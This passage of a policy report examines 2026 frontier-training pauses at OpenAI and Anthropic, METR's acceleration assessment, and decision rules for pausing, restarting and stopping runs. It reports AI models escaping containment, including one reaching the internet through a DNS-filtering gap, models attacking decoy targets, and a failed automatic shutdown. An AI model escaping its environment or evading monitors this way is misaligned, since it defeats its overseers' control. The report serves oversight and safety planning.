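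OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave as the July models had. Staff recreated the conditions of that breach and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognises a decoy may behave better than it would in a real network.

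### Which event caused which stop?

OpenAI has explained the two-week RL pause in different ways. Its 18 August statement presented the pause as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra result. The same day, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that after the breach it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure.

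| What OpenAI stopped or changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models with code or online tools in research clusters | The July breach |
| RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Mainly the July breach, with the Astra result adding urgency |
| Astra work that lacked the new controls | The Astra result |
| Monitoring extended to every use of Astra with tools | The Astra result |
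| The largest planned RL run | Both |

OpenAI gave no start or end date for the two-week pause in either statement. If the pause began by the end of July, it was at least half over when OpenAI announced the Astra result, so the threshold can explain at most the second half.

The hold on the large RL run is more relevant to a model that crosses a threshold partway through training. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so it could have made a model that might already be Critical more capable. OpenAI kept this run on hold for longer than the others while it did smaller-scale training and gathered evidence about the model's behaviour. It is unclear whether the large run had begun, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August but said on 1 September that the run had been "restarted". If it had not begun, OpenAI had no half-trained model to protect or partial progress to lose.

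### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

OpenAI did more than it had promised in one respect. Its duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, but it paused some work when it only suspected that Astra had reached it. If it had waited for a firm rating, unprotected work on the model could have continued for another 25 days.

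In another respect, OpenAI did less than a literal reading of its promise required. It had promised to "halt further development", but it let Astra work continue wherever the new controls were in place. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt ended once it specified the safeguards, which it did on 7 August, the same day the duty might have begun. That reading is defensible because the promise was loosely written. But the controls OpenAI listed that day were general categories, such as "additional monitoring", which outsiders could not have used to check whether a particular training job was safe enough.

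The order of events also meant that the promise was never really tested. When OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, the large RL run had resumed four days earlier and release was two days away. The company judged in the same statement that the safeguards were sufficient, so the declaration did not stop any work. I don't think this shows bad faith, since the evidence took time to gather, but a company can choose when its strictest duties begin by choosing the date of the formal rating.

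### The second pause, in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model that OpenAI was training on a search task reached the outside network. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described it as an internal research model. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to 吴's report for Chinese state television, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). But the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic shutdown failed, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) explains.

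OpenAI had set a rule in August for this kind of emergency. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alarm came 15 minutes after the escape, so they should have stopped this run within about 45 minutes of the escape. The run continued for roughly an hour and three quarters beyond that limit, or two hours if Forkast is right to count the two and a half hours from the alarm.

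OpenAI's detection worked well, and people were looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, but they could not end the run promptly. Such a delay matters more in training than in an ordinary test, because the software keeps adjusting the weights while people decide what to do. It also shows why a company should try out its stop procedure before a run begins.

OpenAI published its account on 25 September and said it had paused training, testing and tool use for its newest generation of models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July breach had proved insufficient. OpenAI considered the new escape less serious than that breach. It closed the gap with two independent layers of protection, and the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

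OpenAI did not resume the run in which the escape had happened. It planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The training had already penalised such escapes, but the penalty had not been enough. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, and the company warned that it might need to pause temporarily again.

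OpenAI's pause was voluntary, and no capability threshold played a part in it. OpenAI's promise to halt depends on what a model can do, and this model had only shown that it would leave its environment when it found a way out. OpenAI's published policy gave no guidance on how long the pause should last or what should end it.

### Anthropic's position in August

Anthropic did not at first think it needed a pause like OpenAI's. In August it said its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that both companies were releasing some models more slowly, but that neither was stopping.

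But Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July and August and disclosed three escapes, according to 北京商报. An outside partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly, and the models reached real servers. Two of the affected organisations didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

The newspaper adds that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, freezing the configuration of some RL environments and pausing non-essential training. If this is right, Anthropic had also stopped some training by late September because of an accident. The newspaper doesn't say how much training was paused.

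### A threshold for the speed of research

In November, Anthropic crossed the threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The July version of its policy measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

To settle this, staff have to measure many models over time, estimate how fast the scores are rising, and compare that rate with the rate in an earlier period. A single test of a checkpoint isn't enough. Staff can also reach different answers from the same data, and Anthropic's August risk report was an early example.

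In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was much less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

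METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, yet a reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold.

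In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant to give an early warning, so a company can be late in announcing that a model has crossed it even if the model is safe for now.

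### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's review was part of a larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

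METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale described in the section on forecasting.

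| How METR measured the pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 1.4 figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.9 figure. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later acceleration is measurement error, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

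METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, so a rule that counted only AI's contribution would not yet apply. Anthropic's rule is less demanding because it measures the total pace and requires only that AI is plausibly a large part of the cause.

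Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

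Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted.

The public numbers are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that it has doubled its pace. To accept the doubling, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. There is some reason to trust that judgement, because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

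Mowshowitz also explains why outsiders could easily have missed the change. Anthropic's unreleased models show a lasting change of pace, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The released models alone could be explained by one jump, with Claude Mythos. A company can therefore cross a threshold of this kind without any sign in its products.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

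In early November, Anthropic was preparing to go public. It wrote in its investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. She concluded on 6 November, from the published report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

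In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. This is a good rule because it gives developers time to prepare. A developer that waits until it has measured a doubling will learn of it only after months at the faster pace. But the rule also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without saying whether its July models had met it. If they had, the announcement came almost four months late.

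The declaration did not by itself stop any training. Anthropic's current policy promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations, so the main question after crossing the threshold was which situation the company was in. Nine days after the declaration, Anthropic's shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81 billion.

### The delay to January

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay would give the company time to protect the weights better and improve the model's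 alignment. Amodei added that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's existing models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

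Anthropic probably went further than its policy required. One of the policy's conditional promises applies when there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every such rival has contained the risks of its models, which would be hard to claim two months after OpenAI's second escape. Anthropic can still resume whenever it decides that it has done enough.

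Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. A third said that transferring staff was a real sacrifice. The transfer is the best evidence that the delay is real, but outsiders can't measure how much Anthropic's plans changed because it has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

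Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have minded. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially so soon after an initial public offering, but it does not support the fear that any company's share price will fall if it slows down for safety.

### How much time did the delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model used for the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

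The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and data, and the January run can use what they learn. The model may come later than planned but be better than the one they would have trained in November.

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. This could matter more because it interrupts the cycle in which a new model immediately helps build the next.

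| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants to see in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on generous assumptions. For the first row, the forecasters assumed that the company would keep the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, although Anthropic has promised only to try it. For the second, they assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

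Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. He argues that making the risks very small would take years, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The two-to-three-day estimate is a fair objection to presenting the delay as a way to slow the whole field. It is less relevant to Amodei's stated reason, which was to protect the weights better before there is a more capable model to steal. The delay will have been worthwhile for that purpose if security is better in January, even if AI progress as a whole hardly slows.

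### How the cases compare

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible Critical ability, soon after a breach | A model reached the outside network | A higher safety standard for the next model |
| Warning time | A few days of test results | None before the escape, with an alarm within 15 minutes | Months of data on faster progress |
| Stopped | Two weeks of RL, one large RL run, and Astra work without the new controls | Training, testing and tool use for the newest models | Pretraining of the next model |
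| Continued | Smaller runs and Astra work that met the controls | Public products | Research and existing products |
| Outside checks | Plans for government and independent tests of Astra | None reported | METR's study before the delay, and embedded evaluators |
| Condition for restarting | New security and alignment requirements in place | Gap closed, and a new run with more safeguards | Anthropic satisfied with its progress |
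| Told the public | The day after the Astra finding, but later for the RL pause | Five days after the escape | In the last days of November, when training had been due to start that month |

Each company's options depended heavily on how much warning it had. Anthropic acted before pretraining began, so it had no unfinished model to secure and no run to abandon. OpenAI had to sort through jobs already under way in August, and it lost an entire run in September. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose when to act, while OpenAI was responding to events. Still, it supports putting effort into forecasts and early tests, since stopping is least disruptive before a run starts.

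Most company policies tell a developer what to do when a model gains a dangerous ability. In 2026, what a model had done was at least as important a trigger. A model can escape from a badly protected environment even when its abilities are well below the Critical level. A developer that has planned only for alarming test scores will have to improvise when its monitoring system raises an alarm in the middle of a run.

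Outside checks were weakest when it came to restarting training. OpenAI said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, but it didn't say that any of them had to approve the large run before it resumed. METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research doesn't show whether the weights are secure enough for the next model. Amodei says that outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. They might be able to judge this in January, but he hasn't said that they must approve the training before it starts.

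The restart conditions were vague. OpenAI resumed its large run after putting new requirements in place, and another model escaped 23 days later. It is not clear whether that model came from the restarted run, but the escape shows that OpenAI resumed frontier training before it had tested all its containment and shutdown systems well enough. A more useful condition would have been a successful drill in which staff detected a simulated escape and stopped the run within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allowed.

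Both companies told the public more than their policies required, though often after the fact. OpenAI announced the Astra result within a day but disclosed the two-week RL pause only after it ended. Anthropic revealed its delay in the month pretraining was due to begin, and the public version of its August report was more confident than the private version supported. Each company decided what outsiders would learn and when, so outsiders had little chance to question a decision before the company acted on it.

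## How should a developer decide whether to pause, continue or go back?

A developer should pause training when the harm it expects to prevent outweighs the losses from the delay. The possible harm is so large that it can justify a pause even if the model is probably still below the threshold. But restricting what the model can do may be enough without a pause, and stopping a run doesn't protect the weights already saved. There is little time to design a procedure after a warning, so the developer should decide before training who can stop the run and what must happen before it resumes.

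### From more tests to abandoning the model

The options below run from mildest to strongest, and a developer can combine them.

| Option | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with more tests | Some of the risk of missing a dangerous ability | The model keeps improving and acting as before |
| Restrict access and tools | Much of the risk from staff misuse and from the model's own actions | Theft, and further growth in the ability |
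| Stop the stage that adds the ability | Most further growth in that ability | The ability the model already has |
| Stop the whole run | All further growth, and harmful actions during training | Theft or misuse of stored checkpoints |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The ability itself, if the earlier version really lacks it | Theft of the later version, and the ability's return in new training |
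| Abandon the model | The company's own use of it, and future theft if staff delete every copy | Copies that thieves already have |

Restricting a model's tools can in effect stop part of its training run. Reinforcement learning (RL) on programming tasks requires running code, so a developer that blocks code execution also halts that training, as OpenAI did temporarily after the July breach.

Stopping only one stage of training makes sense if the developer knows where the ability comes from. Suppose the model in the earlier example learned to exploit unknown software flaws during RL on programming tasks. The developer could stop that RL on day 60 and continue with safety training. It would have to keep testing the model, because other training can improve the general reasoning that attacks require.

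Pausing training does not by itself prevent theft, because thieves can still copy stored checkpoints. The developer should therefore begin any pause by moving the dangerous checkpoints to more secure storage and giving fewer people access to them. Deleting most of them would leave thieves fewer targets, but staff need some of them to work out when the dangerous ability appeared.

Going back discards the training done since the earlier checkpoint. If a developer uses 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, a day of training costs $4.8 million, so returning from day 60 to day 40 wastes $96 million of computing. The developer must first retest the day-40 checkpoint with the methods that revealed the ability, since the original tests may have missed it. It must also change the training, or the ability will probably return.

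One possible change is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this may reliably keep models from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also expensive and error-prone, and it can lower the quality of the data. It is probably more useful against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software uses the same skills as ordinary programming. If the model learned the material early in pretraining, the developer may have to go back months.

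### A simple rule for pausing

A developer can compare the benefits and costs of a pause with a simple rule. It should pause if

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance that the model is over the threshold, L is the expected loss if a model over the threshold continues training, s is the share of that loss that a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing. L should include harm to everyone, not only to the company.

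The figures in this example are invented. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 14 days at $2 an hour each costs $67 million. Suppose L is $5 billion, which could represent a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, and a pause would prevent 80% of that loss. If the model is over the threshold, the pause prevents $4 billion of expected loss. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is above 67 ÷ 4,000, or about 1.7%.

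The next table shows how this break-even chance changes with the other assumptions.

| Expected loss if the model is over the threshold | Pause prevents 80% | Pause prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17% | 67% |
| $5 billion | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| $50 billion | 0.17% | 0.67% |

p has to be the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold at the time of the proposed pause. In the earlier forecasting example, the model had a 27% chance of crossing before the end of the run, but only a 7% chance of having crossed by day 44. A developer that used 27% as p on the first day would pause a model that could hardly do anything yet.

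A pause also has to be better than the milder options. Suppose restricting access and tools costs $10 million and prevents 60% of the loss, or $3 billion. The restrictions are worthwhile if p is above 0.33%. Stopping the whole run would prevent another $1 billion of loss but cost another $57 million, so it is better only if p is above 5.7%. Between 0.33% and 5.7%, the developer should restrict the model and continue training.

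Test results change the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose that probability is 7% before a test that detects 70% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the test raises an alarm, the probability rises to 35%, and the developer should stop the run. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 2.4%, which is low enough to continue but too high to lift the restrictions.

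### What the rule leaves out

The biggest problem is that nobody knows L. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past AI incidents, so risk estimates depend mostly on models and expert judgement. Such estimates are least reliable for rare catastrophes and for dangers nobody has thought of. In the table, a tenfold error in L changes the break-even chance tenfold, so a company that wants to continue can easily choose a value of L that allows it to.

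The company can make it harder to push the estimate towards a convenient answer by fixing its estimate of L before it sees the test results. Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving different parts of an estimate to different assessors, so that it is harder for any one person to skew the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the materials, and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon.

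A pause may prevent a smaller share of the loss if a rival is about to release a model with the same ability, because criminals may soon have access to that ability anyway. But a pause still stops the developer's own model from breaking out of its training environment. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts its rivals' expected models as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

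The rule can also underestimate the cost of a pause. Delaying the model delays revenue, research and benefits to the public, such as help for defenders looking for software flaws. If these losses come to $500 million in the example, the break-even chance rises from 1.7% to 14%. Company revenue is a poor guide to this cost because it may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

However, a developer can use the chips for other work during a pause. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August slowdown, and according to Fortune, other research and product work continued. If half of the chips in the example have equally useful work to do, the cost of a two-week pause falls to $34 million and the break-even chance falls to 0.84%.

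Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform such decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. A developer should use the rule the same way. It is useful mainly because staff have to write down their assumptions to apply it, so others can see which one the answer depends on.

### Limits from other industries

Many industries set two limits for risk in advance. Above the higher limit, an activity can't go ahead, whatever it would cost to stop. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace this approach to a British law of 1974 and find it in the nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries.

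ALARP is stricter than a rule that weighs costs against benefits. If "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit (another invented figure), the developer in the example should pause at 0.56% instead of 1.7%. Critics find the standard vague and say it can make companies too cautious. Some bias towards safety is still reasonable here, because a developer can restart a paused run but can't recover stolen weights.

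A developer should also set an upper limit beyond which the calculation no longer applies. For instance, the developer could refuse to train any model that can attack well-protected systems until staff have shown that they can shut the run down.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies, by contrast, each apply their own thresholds and often leave out a safety margin. A company can correct part of this by having its board set the limits before training, so that the team building the model doesn't choose them after seeing the results.

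A developer should add up its risks from different dangers. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly judge each danger separately, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being over the threshold in each of three areas, and the chances are independent. Each chance is below the 1.7% break-even chance, but the chance that the model is over at least one threshold is almost 3%. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

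Developers can't simply copy an acceptable level of risk from another industry, because these levels vary widely across industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequencies that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

### Should training continue or stop by default?

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on the default. A developer can continue until someone shows that the model is dangerous, which risks missing a dangerous model, or stop until someone shows that training is safe enough, which risks stopping a harmless one.

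When a developer expects a model to cross the threshold, but not soon, continuing is usually the better default. If each model has a 1% chance of having already crossed, pausing 100 such runs for two weeks each would cost $6.7 billion under the earlier assumptions but prevent only $4 billion in losses. The developer should keep training while it prepares safeguards, and change the default when the model reaches the safety buffer.

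After a surprise alarm, stopping is the better default. If the chance of a crossing is 35%, the same 100 pauses would still cost $6.7 billion but prevent $140 billion in losses. A surprise also means the forecast was wrong, so the developer may have underestimated other abilities and built safeguards that are too weak. OpenAI partly followed this approach in August, when it paused Astra work that lacked the new controls because it could not rule out a Critical ability.

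Company policies tend to be better suited to either expected or unexpected threshold crossings. Ziosi and colleagues describe some thresholds as tripwires, which lead to a decision such as stopping development but include little detail about safeguards. Other companies attach particular safeguards to each level of ability. That works well for an expected crossing, because staff know what to build, but a developer also needs a tripwire for unexpected ones.

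### Using a safety case to decide when to restart

If the default is to stop until training is safe enough, someone has to define "safe enough", or the pause could last indefinitely. Developers increasingly use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes these as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. For an unfinished model, the claim can be narrower, such as that continuing this run for the next two weeks in this environment poses an acceptable risk.

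The developer then has to list what must be true for the claim to hold. The conditions might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitoring will detect an attempt, that staff can stop the run in time, and that the weights are well protected. Each condition needs evidence, such as the results of a simulated attack. The developer also has to show that the safeguards will still be strong enough if the model improves before the next test.

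The escape of an OpenAI model in September shows how a safety case can fail. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, because the model got out through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. Monitoring did detect the escape, but the automatic stop failed, so detection alone wasn't enough.

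Safety cases are still useful despite this failure. OpenAI had stated its assumptions, so staff could tell that one had failed and stop the run. Developers should automatically treat the failure of any essential assumption as a reason to pause, even if no harm has occurred.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. Safety cases were developed for mature systems and are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. They also can't rule out unknown dangers, so a polished document may create a false sense of safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* instead favours rebuilding AI safety cases on the established methods of safety engineering. That would help with known risks, but it wouldn't resolve the objection about unknown ones. A developer should therefore need a safety case to restart a run, but should still carry out the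 tests and monitoring that might prove it wrong.

The people who approve a safety case need to understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that safety cases may become detached from the understanding needed for good decisions. It lists what a decision-maker needs to understand: the decision itself, how others have framed it, the system in its setting, and the reasons for thinking the system safe enough. A developer could check this by asking each approver to explain, without help, which assumption is weakest and what would happen if it failed. Such checks matter more as AI systems write more of the evidence.

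### Preparing before the alarm

The length of a pause depends largely on how much work remains when it starts. Suppose the necessary safeguards take 30 days to build. If staff start after the alarm, the pause costs $144 million in idle chips. If they start 20 days earlier, the pause lasts only 10 days and costs $48 million. Even if the safeguards cost $10 million and would be wasted if the model never crossed the threshold, starting early is worthwhile when the chance of needing them is above about 9%. In the forecasting example, that chance is 27%.

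OpenAI did much of this work during its August slowdown, and wrote that it had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest RL run, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Developers should start with the safeguards that are most likely to keep working. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety-critical industries such as nuclear power rank protections by effectiveness. Designing the danger out comes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions for users. By this logic, a training environment with no internet connection is better than a filter that blocks forbidden connections, and a filter is better than an instruction telling the model to stay offline. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had barred internet access before it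 resumed training.

### Who can stop a run, and how quickly?

A promise to pause is of limited use without a procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for its policy on halting development, although the company had clearly promised to pause if it could not reduce a risk enough. The assessment recommended thresholds clear enough to make the decision to pause unambiguous, and a process for carrying it out.

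Stopping a run should be much easier than restarting it. Any senior member of the safety, security or research team on duty should be able to stop a run alone, without asking the executive responsible for the model. Restarting should require several people to agree, including at least one who has no responsibility for the model's schedule. In the example, an unnecessary one-hour stop costs $200,000, which is a small loss compared with letting a real escape continue while managers discuss it.

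Deadlines should depend on the kind of alarm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. Its teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm (see the previous section), so a run could continue for an hour after the activity is flagged even if everyone meets the targets. For a suspected escape, it would be safer to stop the run at once and investigate afterwards.

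A capability test allows more time, but an inconclusive result still needs a deadline. Otherwise the company can keep calling the result unclear while training continues. The following timetable would be workable for the test on day 60.

| Day of the run | What the developer does if the result is unclear |
|---|---|
| 60 | Restricts tools and access, secures the checkpoints, and stops the stage that may be adding the ability |
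| 61 | Informs the board and chooses independent reviewers |
| 67 | Completes a second test with better tools and fine-tuning |
| 74 | Treats the model as over the threshold and stops the whole run, unless the reviewers agree that it is below |

A clear alarm would stop the whole run on day 60. The exact periods are a matter of judgement, and a complicated test may need longer. But the developer should be able to extend a deadline only while the risky stage remains stopped.

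### Conditions for restarting

The developer should write the restart conditions before the run and add to them once it knows what went wrong. For its September pause, OpenAI set two conditions, according to TechSpot: it would confirm that its fixes worked and complete more adversarial testing. These were sensible conditions, but they didn't say how much testing was enough or who would judge the results. A developer could make them more precise by requiring that:

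- staff have found the cause, and a team that did not build the fix has tried to defeat it;
- the reviewers have approved a new safety case that covers the model's likely improvement before the next test;
- staff have stopped a realistic practice run within the time limit;
- a smaller run has finished under the new safeguards without a serious alarm.

OpenAI used smaller runs this way before restarting its large one in August. Small runs are useful but, like capability tests, can miss rare events. After 300 attempts without an escape, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 escapes in an RL run with a million attempts. The developer therefore needs several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail together, and permission to restart should expire at the next scheduled test.

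Reviewers should see the raw test results and the failed attempts to break the safeguards, not only the company's summary. Their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the model's release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk limit could trigger a notice to the board or further tests by outsiders. Outside testers would be especially useful after an unexpected result, because the company's own team has just missed something.

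### Rehearsing the stop

Staff should practise stopping a run, both before training begins and regularly afterwards. A useful drill starts with a simulated escape that the team on duty doesn't expect, and measures the time until the last chip stops running the job. It should test the automatic and manual stops separately, since one can fail while the other works.

The drill should also check what happens when the safety equipment fails. Koessler and colleagues list redundancy and fail-safe design among the principles of safe engineering. A redundant system would have a second way to stop the run, such as cutting off the network and power. A fail-safe system would continue training only while it received a regular signal from the monitoring system, so a broken connection would stop the run automatically.

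If a drill fails, the developer should repair the system and repeat the drill before training continues. In the example, stopping all 100,000 chips for an hour costs about 0.3% as much as stopping them for two weeks, so cost is a poor reason to skip drills.

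## Should someone other than the developer be able to stop a training run?

In every pause of 2026, the developer alone decided when to stop and when to resume. An outside body should share that power. A public agency has time to review a run that the developer expects to cross a threshold. If a run crosses one unexpectedly, only someone already inside the company can act fast enough. Outsiders can measure a run's computation fairly well, but they can't confirm a dangerous ability without testing the model.

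### How one company's result could stop the others

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous test result at one company should stop related work at all the leading ones. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone had worked out what should happen at rival companies, which might be close to the same result. Their scheme has five steps:

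1. The developer or an outside tester checks frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold.

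During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which would require not publishing the weights of frontier models in the first place. Alaga and Schuett also suggest setting the safety threshold for restarting higher than the danger threshold that caused the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

A pause of this kind is expensive. In the previous section's example, stopping 100,000 chips for two weeks cost $67 million, so five developers of that size would together lose $336 million. Alaga and Schuett therefore want only rare and serious results to trigger a pause, but they don't propose a threshold.

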